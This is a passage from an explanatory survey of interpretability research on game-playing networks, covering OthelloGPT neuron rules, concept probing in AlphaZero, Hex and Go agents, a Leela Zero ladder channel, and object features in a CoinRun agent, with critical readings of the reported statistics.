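A probe can read the board from OthelloGPT's activations, but it doesn't show how the network computes it. OthelloGPT can't update the board after every move, as a programmer would, because it processes all the moves in parallel through only eight layers, and the finished board for one move is ready too late to help compute the next.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one small part of what the network does instead. At one point in a game, its estimate for C4 changed between two layers from undecided to "theirs". Much of the change came from neuron L1N421, which appeared to follow this rule:

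```
IF    A4 has just been played
AND   B4 is not empty
AND   C4 is not empty
THEN  mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"
```

These squares run down a single column. "Mine" refers to the player about to move, so the opponent has just played A4. If the squares below it are full, the opponent may well have trapped a line of discs there, and those discs would now be "theirs".

But that is only a guess, since A4 might have trapped discs in another direction. In the case study's 50 games, the neuron was inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty, as the rule predicts, and active in the other 44. In seven of those 44, B4 or C4 was "mine", so the neuron pushed the estimate the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4 at the latest. The rule is therefore a better predictor of when the neuron is active than the neuron is of who owns the discs.

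The case study also traced how an empty B4 suppresses L1N421. Three attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from earlier moves) pass on whether B4 has been played. If it hasn't, another neuron, L0N377, becomes active and suppresses L1N421. The case study didn't trace the mechanism for C4, which was the empty square in only one of the six games. The condition about empty squares came from looking at exceptions in these same 50 games, so it needs testing on new ones.

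Even if the rule is right, it explains only part of the original change. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the shift in the estimate for C4, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from A4 having been played, so A4's effect through this neuron accounts for about 22% of the shift. Other neurons, with their own rules, also contributed.

The wider 2024 project behind this case study also examined how the network works out legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. In layers 4 to 6, neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 covered 75% of these patterns. Each of these neurons was tied to one move and often responded to several patterns that made that move legal. The researchers excluded neurons that were active in every position. Their best guess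 was that OthelloGPT had learned many separate rules instead of one compact algorithm.

### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

Tracing L1N421 by hand took many steps, and OthelloGPT has 16,384 such neurons. In November 2025, another group of researchers automated the search for rules:

1. They ran the network on 6,000 games and recorded each neuron's activation in every position, along with facts about the board. These included whether each square was empty, mine or theirs, and whether a disc there had just been placed or flipped.
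2. For each neuron, they fitted a regression tree, which predicts the activation by asking up to four yes-or-no questions about the board.
3. They kept the paths through the tree that led to high activations. Each path is a set of conditions joined by AND, and a neuron with several such paths has a rule in which they are joined by OR.
4. They built a search tool in which a user enters a pattern, such as "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine", and gets back the neurons whose rules match it.

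An invented tree for a neuron like L5N1393 might look like this:

```
Is D1 theirs?
  no  -> predict 0.0
  yes -> Is E2 mine?
           no  -> predict 0.1
           yes -> Is C0 empty?
                    no  -> predict 0.2
                    yes -> predict 2.4
```

Only one path ends in a high prediction, so the rule is "D1 theirs AND E2 mine AND C0 empty". If another line of discs also activated the neuron, a second path would end in a high prediction, and the rule would combine the two paths with OR.

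The formula searches used for Blackjack and LunarLander treat each neuron as either active or inactive. A regression tree predicts the activation value, so its rule must also account for how active the neuron is. In layer 5, the trees achieved an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. For a neuron just above this threshold, the tree still leaves almost 30% of the variation unexplained. Neurons with good rules were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, while earlier layers seemed to spread information about the board over many neurons.

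The researchers also tried lasso, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few board facts, and RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns a list of IF–THEN rules. The trees did better than both on every measure. Lasso probably did worse partly because a weighted sum can't express AND. If a neuron's activation is 3 when three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, a sum that adds 1 for each condition wrongly predicts 2 when only two hold. RIPPER can express AND, but it sorts positions into classes instead of predicting a number.

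A tree that fits a neuron's activity well doesn't establish what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 has just been flipped", two added the information that G2 was now "theirs", and the other two had different effects related to G2. The 2024 project found an even sharper contrast between activity and effect in layer 7, the last layer. Some neurons there were active when a particular move was legal, but ablating them raised the move's probability by 15% on average. The researchers suggest that these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly, because training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same probability.

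### What happens when the matching neurons are switched off

To test whether the network uses neurons as their rules suggest, the 2025 researchers compared two reasons why the same move could be legal. For each square, they chose two patterns equally far from the centre of the board, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control, and set the neurons that matched the target to zero. They then compared positions where the target made the move legal with positions where the control did.

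This is a well-chosen comparison. If the neurons simply promoted the move whatever the reason for its legality, or if ablating them damaged the network in general, both conditions should suffer about equally. The target condition suffered more on every measure:

| Effect of ablation | 60 squares: target / control | Ratio | 48 squares: target / control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 / 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 / 0.682 | 2.7 |
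| Average fall in probability | 0.057 / 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 / 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Average fall in accuracy | 0.0059 / 0.0030 | 2.0 | 0.0016 / 0.00065 | 2.5 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.287 / 0.094 | 3.1 | 0.344 / 0.079 | 4.4 |
| Share of cases below 5% | 0.191 / 0.062 | 3.1 | 0.239 / 0.040 | 6.0 |
| Share of cases below 1% | 0.058 / 0.015 | 3.9 | 0.077 / 0.0076 | 10 |

The researchers' main claim is that the damage was about 5–10 times greater along the target pattern, but only two of the twelve ratios are that large. Both come from the smaller set of squares. Over all 60 playable squares, every ratio is below 4.

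The smaller set leaves out the 12 squares around the four starting discs. The researchers suggest that these squares share more of their neurons, which may well be true. But they excluded the squares after getting weak results there, so the figures for all 60 squares are the safer estimate.

The choice of measure matters even more. A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. When a move's logit falls by *d* and the others stay the same, its weight relative to the other moves is multiplied by e^(−*d*). The average fall of 1.612 leaves about 20% of the original weight, and the control's average fall of 0.723 leaves about 49%. Reducing the weight to 1% would take a fall of about 4.6.

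Counting only such extreme falls can turn a moderate difference in averages into a large ratio. Suppose the falls in each condition followed a bell curve around that condition's average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2.3% of target cases and 0.5% of control cases would then fall by more than 4.6, a ratio of nearly 5, although the averages differ by a factor of only 2.2. The "10-fold" effect here means that near-total loss of a move was ten times as common, though it still occurred in only 7.7% of cases.

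Accuracy has the opposite problem of barely changing when ablation has a large effect. In one example, ablation cut the logit for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, which left the move with about 1% of its original weight. But the illegal moves had logits of about 2.19, so D1 still ranked above them and counted as a correct prediction. Accuracy over the 60 squares was still 99.4% with the target neurons ablated.

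The network evidently has other ways to recognise these moves. One reason may be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups to form. Nanda saw signs of such backups with L5N1393. Copying its activation into the second game restored most of C0's score, but no single neuron that Nanda replaced in the first game was necessary. Ablation may therefore understate what the matching neurons normally contribute.

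### The neurons without good rules

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 had an R² below 0.7. Some may follow rules that are too long for the trees. For example, a tree limited to four questions can't check all five squares involved in a move that captures three discs in a line: the empty square, the three with opposing discs, and the one with the player's own disc at the end.

Other neurons may respond to something missing from the list of board facts. The 2024 project found "clock neurons", whose activity depends mainly on how many moves the players have made. These could be useful because corner and edge squares are rarely legal moves early on. Superposition is another possible explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, says it limits how well rules can fit single neurons, though Zhang's experiments used a smaller network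 and a 6-by-6 board.

L5N1393 looks simple but is hard to describe with a short rule. When Nanda plotted its activations over many positions, nearly all the positions with high activations had the expected diagonal. But many positions with the diagonal had negative activations, so the neuron must also depend on something else. As a predictor of high activation, the diagonal therefore had high recall but lower precision.

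How the network works out which discs flip has proved especially hard to explain in terms of single neurons. A bachelor's thesis project began with neuron L1N1411, which seemed to be active when a line of discs ending at C2 had to flip. The student defined a family of such rules, each with an end square, a direction and a number of discs from one to six, and matched neurons to them using 10,000 games. To test whether those neurons were enough to work out the flips, the student kept only the neurons whose rules applied to each move and set all the others in the layer to their average values.

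This worked no better than setting every neuron in the layer to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that much of the layer stayed intact. The test covered only one family of rules and used a loose standard for matching, and the student couldn't exclude a bug in the code. The result is still evidence against the idea that the network handles flipping with a collection of simple rules, each carried out by one neuron, even though the first neuron had behaved as expected.

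Some of the computation may happen in attention heads rather than in these neurons. The same project found that attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Excluding empty squares, a simplified version of this process predicted the attention layers' colours with 82% accuracy.

The network may also take shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer in which their probes could read all 64 squares correctly, and the first in which the network's predicted moves were correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a cruder check may be enough. Editing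 the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

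## Human concepts and machine concepts in chess, Hex and Go

AlphaZero learned to win by playing against itself, whereas OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game, so if its network contains human ideas about strategy, it can't have copied them from people.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* examines AlphaZero's neural network without the search. The network's main body is a stack of 20 blocks, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, arranged in 256 channels with one number per square.

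McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program that evaluates positions using hand-written scores for things like king safety, mobility and threats. The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The positions came from human games, and the team trained each probe on up to 100,000 of them.

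With so many activations to draw on, an ordinary linear probe could fit accidents of the sample. The team therefore used sparse regression, which adds a cost for every non-zero weight. If c is the concept's true value and p is the probe's prediction, it minimises

average of (p − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|),

where λ sets the size of the cost. This form of penalty tends to make most weights exactly zero, so the probe has to manage with a small share of the activations.

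A separate probe was trained for each concept at every block and at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. The scores for one concept form a grid, called a what-when-where plot, with blocks along one side and training steps along the other. For numerical concepts, the score is R² on new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, it is 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0. The edges of the grid for the raw board and the untrained network serve as controls.

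Three concepts gave quite different plots:

- **Stockfish's overall evaluation** was almost unreadable early in training. Its score began to climb after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards R² was above 0.75 by block 10.
- **Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move** became steadily easier to read from block to block. The answer depends on a move that nobody has played yet, so the network must do some looking ahead without the search.
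- **Stockfish's score for threats** was easiest to read in the early blocks of the trained network and much harder to read in later ones. Later blocks may discard this information or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Anyone who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network never computes threats.

The team looked at the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's actual evaluation. In 12 of them the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's evaluation, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to count the capture already. A probe's error can therefore mean that the network evaluates a position differently from the human-written formula, rather than that it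 lacks the concept.

A second training run produced similar plots, although separate runs can settle on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8%.

McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure only correlation, and they explain why it is hard to test causation in chess. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so a researcher can't change one concept without changing the other. Editing the network's activations instead could put it into a state that it never reaches in play.

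### Hex positions that require the concept

Unlike probes, an agent's moves can provide evidence that it uses a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and moves to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex. Hex players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the winner is the first to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. One of the first patterns beginners learn is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

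For each of nine such patterns, the team generated 2,500 boards with and without it and trained probes on the agent's activations. As a control, they scrambled the boards, using the same rearrangement of cells every time. A scrambled board holds the same information but means nothing in Hex, so the team counted only how much more accurate a probe was on real boards than on scrambled ones.

They then built 100 test positions for each pattern. In the tests for useful patterns like the bridge, the agent would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win.

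The agent's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Its search could find the winning reply by trying out moves, and the network was then trained to predict the moves the search chose. For part of training, the full agent could therefore use a pattern that probes could not yet detect in its network. When an agent also uses search, a failed probe of its network is weak evidence about what the agent can do.

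The agent did worst on dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. Filling one wastes a turn, yet the trained agent did so in about 25% of the tests. The team suggest that the agent doesn't avoid wasted moves when they leave the outcome unchanged. Dead cells are well defined and useful to people, but a reward for winning does little to discourage an agent from filling them when it is already winning.

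Probes detected a pattern best in the last layers when it could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful later. Searching a single layer for "the bridge unit" could therefore turn up a unit that responds to only some bridges.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards as the probe, so the link between representation and play remains indirect. They also point out that the agent could pass every test for a useful pattern by following the single rule of blocking a chain that is about to win.

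### Words from Go commentary

Some concepts are hard to write as code. Go players, for example, talk about "shape" and "influence" without agreeing on exact definitions. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used written comments instead of coded definitions. They collected about 10,000 games with move-by-move comments and trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

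They studied two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by self-play. These are some of the AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | empty space surrounded by one player's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
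| me | another word for "eye" | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| opponents | ordinary English word, used as a control | 0.85 | 0.89 |

"Eye" and "me" mean the same thing in Go, so the difference between their scores can't come from how well the networks represent eyes. "Me" is also an English pronoun, and most comments that contain it may have nothing to do with eyes. The control word "opponents" scored higher than most of the Go terms in the table, probably because people use it in particular kinds of position.

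Commentators also leave out what everyone can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used code to check the board for eyes, walls, cuts and ladders, the average AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words in the comments. The low scores for words are therefore due more to the comments than to the networks.

Even so, Go terms were easier to predict than control words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Probes predicted the coded patterns best from early layers and the words best from later ones. The team take this as a sign that later layers hold more abstract ideas, like those in the comments. Another possibility is that later layers mostly represent which moves are good, and that people tend to comment on good moves.

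### What a high probe score leaves open

In the chess experiments described earlier, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether concepts with high probe scores are important to the agent. They compared probe results with the playing strength of networks trained without particular concepts. They conclude that the accuracy of linear probes is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to importance, and recommend also trying more complex probes and removing concepts from the training data.

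A powerful enough probe can compute a concept from activations that merely preserve the board, so its success doesn't show that the network computed the concept. Simple probes can miss a concept that is there.

Familiar positions can also inflate a score. Every ordinary chess game begins from the same arrangement, so certain pieces, pawn structures and plans tend to occur together. Researchers can break these associations by using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. If a concept becomes harder to read in Chess960 positions, the original score depended partly on familiar arrangements.

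A sparse probe gives most activations a weight of zero. McGrath and colleagues found it striking that so few activations were enough, and inferred that AlphaZero's channels specialise. They may be right, but the probe's weights can't identify which channels are specialised. If two units carry exactly the same signal, a probe that gives them weights of 1 and 0 makes the same predictions, and incurs the same sparsity penalty, as one that gives them 0 and 1. The choice between them is arbitrary, and the unit with zero weight may be just as important to the agent.

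Channels cause a further problem, because the probe treats each square of a channel as a separate activation. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A person would recognise the concept immediately from the channel's grid, but a linear probe would need a weight for every square, and the penalty might lead it to keep only the squares where queens are captured most often. The channel could therefore match the concept perfectly and still produce a mediocre probe score.

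### Looking for AlphaZero's own units

McGrath and colleagues also worked from AlphaZero's activations without a list of concepts. They used matrix factorisation to reduce each block's 256 channels to 36 maps of the board, giving 720 maps in total.

A few maps were easy to name. One marked the squares the player's pieces could reach diagonally, and another marked those the opponent's pieces could reach. In the first block, these maps covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later blocks. This makes sense because each step of the network combines information from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's path across the board takes several blocks to compute. Another map, in block 3, seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

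Most of the maps in later blocks had no clear meaning. The 2022 journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* notes a similar limit in probing for human concepts, since most probe scores levelled off or fell after the early blocks. Both approaches therefore reveal most about the first half of the network and little about how it finally chooses a move. Each map also combines channels, so interpreting a map does not show what any single unit does.

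To study single activations, the team measured how each one varied with the pieces on the board across 1.4 million positions. If z is the activation and x is 1 when a certain piece is on a certain square and 0 otherwise, their measure is

cov(z, x) = average of (z × x) − (average of z) × (average of x).

The covariance is positive when the activation tends to be higher with the piece on a given square. The team displayed the results as a chessboard on which the pieces with the highest covariance appear most solid.

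They looked at the first 15 channels of the first block, at the location corresponding to e4. Several seemed to respond to simple arrangements nearby. Channel 6, for example, appeared to detect a row of three pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. But the picture for this channel also showed rooks in two corners, too far away to affect the activation. The arrangement occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks have usually not moved yet.

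Suppose, for example, that the activation z is 4 in the 10% of positions that contain the arrangement and 0 in the rest. A rook is in the corner (x = 1) in 50% of all positions but in 90% of those with the arrangement. The average of z × x is then 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the product of the averages is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The covariance is 0.16, even though the activation doesn't depend on the rook.

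At least two other channels responded to either a bishop or a queen on particular squares, and two more to either a rook or a queen. The pieces in each pair share a way of moving, so "piece that can move diagonally" is a better label for the first group than "bishop".

The team also followed two channels through all 20 blocks. Channel 10 kept responding to opposing pawns in the centre. Channel 8 was associated first with an opposing bishop in the centre, later with an opposing pawn on e4, and finally with a knight attacking e4. A channel can keep its role because each block adds its results to the previous block's activations instead of replacing them. But a label from one block may be wrong in another, as with channel 8.

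These labels are plausible, but they cover a handful of units that the team chose partly by their position in the list. The team did not estimate how many of AlphaZero's units people could label, or switch any off to see whether its moves changed.

### One channel that affects ladders in Leela Zero

Researchers did run that kind of test on Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that closely copies AlphaZero's predecessor. They chose ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The defender has only one sensible reply to each move and loses the whole group when the chase reaches the edge. The group can escape if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in its path.

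The researchers made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The network typically gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

They then ran the network on boards without a breaker while copying in activations from the matching boards that had one. Copying channel 118 alone, in only the first five blocks, moved the log probability 79.9% of the way to its value with a breaker, which lowers the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel, 244, moved the log probability only 15.7% of the way.

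This is much stronger evidence about a unit than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the channel and the agent's preferred move changed as predicted. When they moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely but channel 118 looked almost the same, so "ladder channel" would be the wrong label. The channel seems to signal a stone in the path, and other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder for that stone to break.

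Those other parts are spread across many channels. When the researchers copied each of the 256 channels in turn, throughout the network, 152 had an effect of at least 1%. The result for channel 118 applies to ladders running in one of four directions, and each of the other three directions appears to have a similar channel.

Leela Zero's weights showed that the network stores its estimate for passing (not placing a stone) mainly along the top edge of the board, with a small contribution from the third row from the bottom. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with its best moves in that row than in the same position rotated. Rotation makes no difference to the rules of Go, yet the network made passing two to three times as likely in the unrotated position.

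### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Strong programs may also use ideas that people lack, which a list of human concepts can't include. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares the continuation it prefers with worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers a continuation because it makes more of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along that line. The method therefore looks for a sparse set of weights v such that

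v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ holds one layer's activations along the preferred line, z⁻ₜ holds them along a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 0) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along the worse one. Weights of (1, 0) satisfy the rule, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. Weights of (0, −1) also satisfy it, but they describe a different concept. To narrow the possibilities, the team compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

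*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) first tested the method on human concepts with known answers. In one late layer, the weights ranked new examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but only 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a concept's direction in the activations made AlphaZero's moves more typical of that concept, which is evidence that the network uses at least some of these directions.

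To find ideas that might be new to people, the team used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, and trained it on some of them. If the concept was useful, the student should improve on the rest, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
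- **Is it missing from human games?** They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns of activation in human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

The second filter compares concepts with games people have played, so it can't establish that no player has ever had the idea. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to justify giving up a queen several moves later. AlphaZero's plan combined provoking a weakness, a familiar idea in chess, with a long-term queen sacrifice, which is an unfamiliar combination.

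Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

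Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The gain could still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

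The gain could also have come from an easier second set of puzzles, or from the grandmasters learning to look for strange moves. The team acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They had a good control for the student networks, some of which were trained on random AlphaZero positions. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have helped to distinguish learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style, though players of that strength are hard to recruit.

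## Units that track objects and goals in video games

AlphaZero receives the exact position of every piece, but most video-game agents receive only a picture. They have to pick out a coin or an enemy from the pixels before they can respond to it, so training may produce units that detect objects. Researchers found such units in agents for the platform game CoinRun and for a maze game. A later study of Heist, a game with several targets, found that some layers used the same channels for every object.

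### Coins, enemies and buzzsaws in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player has to avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava and collect a coin at the right-hand end of the level. A program generates each level at random. In 2020, researchers trained a small convolutional network on the game for about two billion steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. The agent sees a single 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has no memory, so the game shows horizontal and vertical speed as the shades of two small squares in the top-left corner. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value function roughly estimates the chance of completing the level.

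Feature visualisation did not show which objects the network detects, because beyond the first layer it produced only featureless clouds of colour. The team tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours, using other objectives and retraining the agent on randomly generated graphics, but nothing worked. They suspect that the method fails because the network needs only simple visual processing to play the game. If a few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to identify a coin, the network never has to learn what a whole coin looks like, and many images that look nothing like the game will activate the same unit.

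Real frames worked better. The team took a few thousand frames, spaced far apart in play, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. Some of the resulting factors responded to coins, buzzsaws, the ends of platforms or the corners of boxes. A factor can mix many channels, but these tended to have nearly all their weight on one, so labelling a factor was almost the same as labelling a single channel.

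A feature can be active without affecting the agent, so the team also factorised each activation's attribution, which measures how much it contributes to the value estimate V:

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂aᵢ).

The average covers a gradual increase of all the layer's activations from zero to their actual values. Suppose a network computes V as 0.6 + 0.1 × (coin activation) − 0.2 × (buzzsaw activation). If the coin activation is 2 and the buzzsaw activation is 1, their attributions are +0.2 and −0.2. V is 0.6, the same as with neither object on screen, but the attributions show that the network responded to both. In the real network, this method picked out features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and anything moving right (including the agent itself).

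These features helped explain some of the network's mistakes. At one point, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

The coin feature also responded strongly to the speed square in the top-left corner when the agent was moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers could use the activation's location to separate the two. A researcher who ranked frames by the feature's highest activation anywhere on the screen would mix coins with fast running and might call the channel polysemantic, even though its meaning at any one location could be clear.

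### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

To test the labels, the team edited the weights that carry a feature's signal to the next layer. If v is the feature's direction and W holds the next layer's weights for one location, the edit replaces W with

W(I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²),

where I is the matrix that leaves activations unchanged. The next layer then ignores whatever part of the activations lies along v. If v has all its weight on one channel, this is the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

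The team ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
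| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The two edits act as controls for each other. The buzzsaw edit did not increase collisions with enemies, and the enemy edit did not increase collisions with buzzsaws. Both would have increased if removing any feature made the agent clumsier.

The last row gives the failure rate of an agent that can't see buzzsaws. The edit raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point rise from making buzzsaws invisible. When the team repeated the editing procedure, they couldn't get past about 50% of that rise without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw feature.

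The enemy edit was not entirely precise. Failures due to enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, or from about 12 levels to 97, which is far too large a rise to be chance. The team suggest that the agent may have failed to notice an enemy moving left, then hit it after it turned round. That explanation would fit the label, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

More recently, *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) identified small memory circuits, or groups of connected components, in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment. Sobotka used gradients to edit these circuits, and the edits succeeded 90% of the time on average.

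### More levels, clearer features

Researchers could find interpretable features in the CoinRun agent only when they trained it on many levels. With 100 fixed levels, the agent's value estimate rose smoothly as it ran, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level, such as visual patterns or whole objects, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clearest features were for objects. It has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the features in later layers were mixtures of objects that the team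 found hard to interpret.

The argument for the "only if" half is stronger. When training has little variety, memorising works as well as learning something general, and memorised details are unlikely to match a human concept. The "if" half can't be strictly true, because training doesn't teach a network to detect something irrelevant to its task, however much that thing varies. The team intended it as a claim about what usually happens.

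They tested the hypothesis by training two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged whether each agent's features focused consistently on the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. Averaging over both agents and both raters gives:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
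| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings behind the rise from 20% to 84% were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. Nobody told the raters how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly the value estimate rose. The team also stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

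The ratings are also hard to interpret because they partly measured how well the agent had learned the game, as well as how easy its features were to recognise. A feature lost marks if background objects affected the value estimate, which happens when a network memorises levels. However, ratings did not always rise with performance. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, agents became better at unseen levels while their ratings stayed low. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen levels, but only about a third of their features were rated interpretable.

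### When the coin moves

Every CoinRun level ended with both a coin and a long wall, and the team realised that this could make attributions misleading. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same in every normal level.

In 2021, other researchers put the coin in random places. Agents trained on normal levels mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. The 2020 team's agent did the same. In one episode the researchers examined closely, the value estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin. Coins in the new places generally had no positive attribution.

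So the 2020 team had correctly found a feature that responded to coins in normal levels and raised the value estimate there, but this did not mean that the agent would go wherever the coin was.

It's less clear what happened to the coin feature. When the researchers factorised the network's attributions again using the new levels, coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. But they chose these features from the new frames instead of following the original one. The new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed squares. The original feature may have stopped responding to coins in unfamiliar places, or it may have responded as before but had less effect on later layers. Recording its activation on the same coin in familiar and unfamiliar places would help distinguish these explanations.

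The researchers also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Agents ran past the coin less often in the test when it had been randomly placed more often during training.

### Channels that follow the cheese

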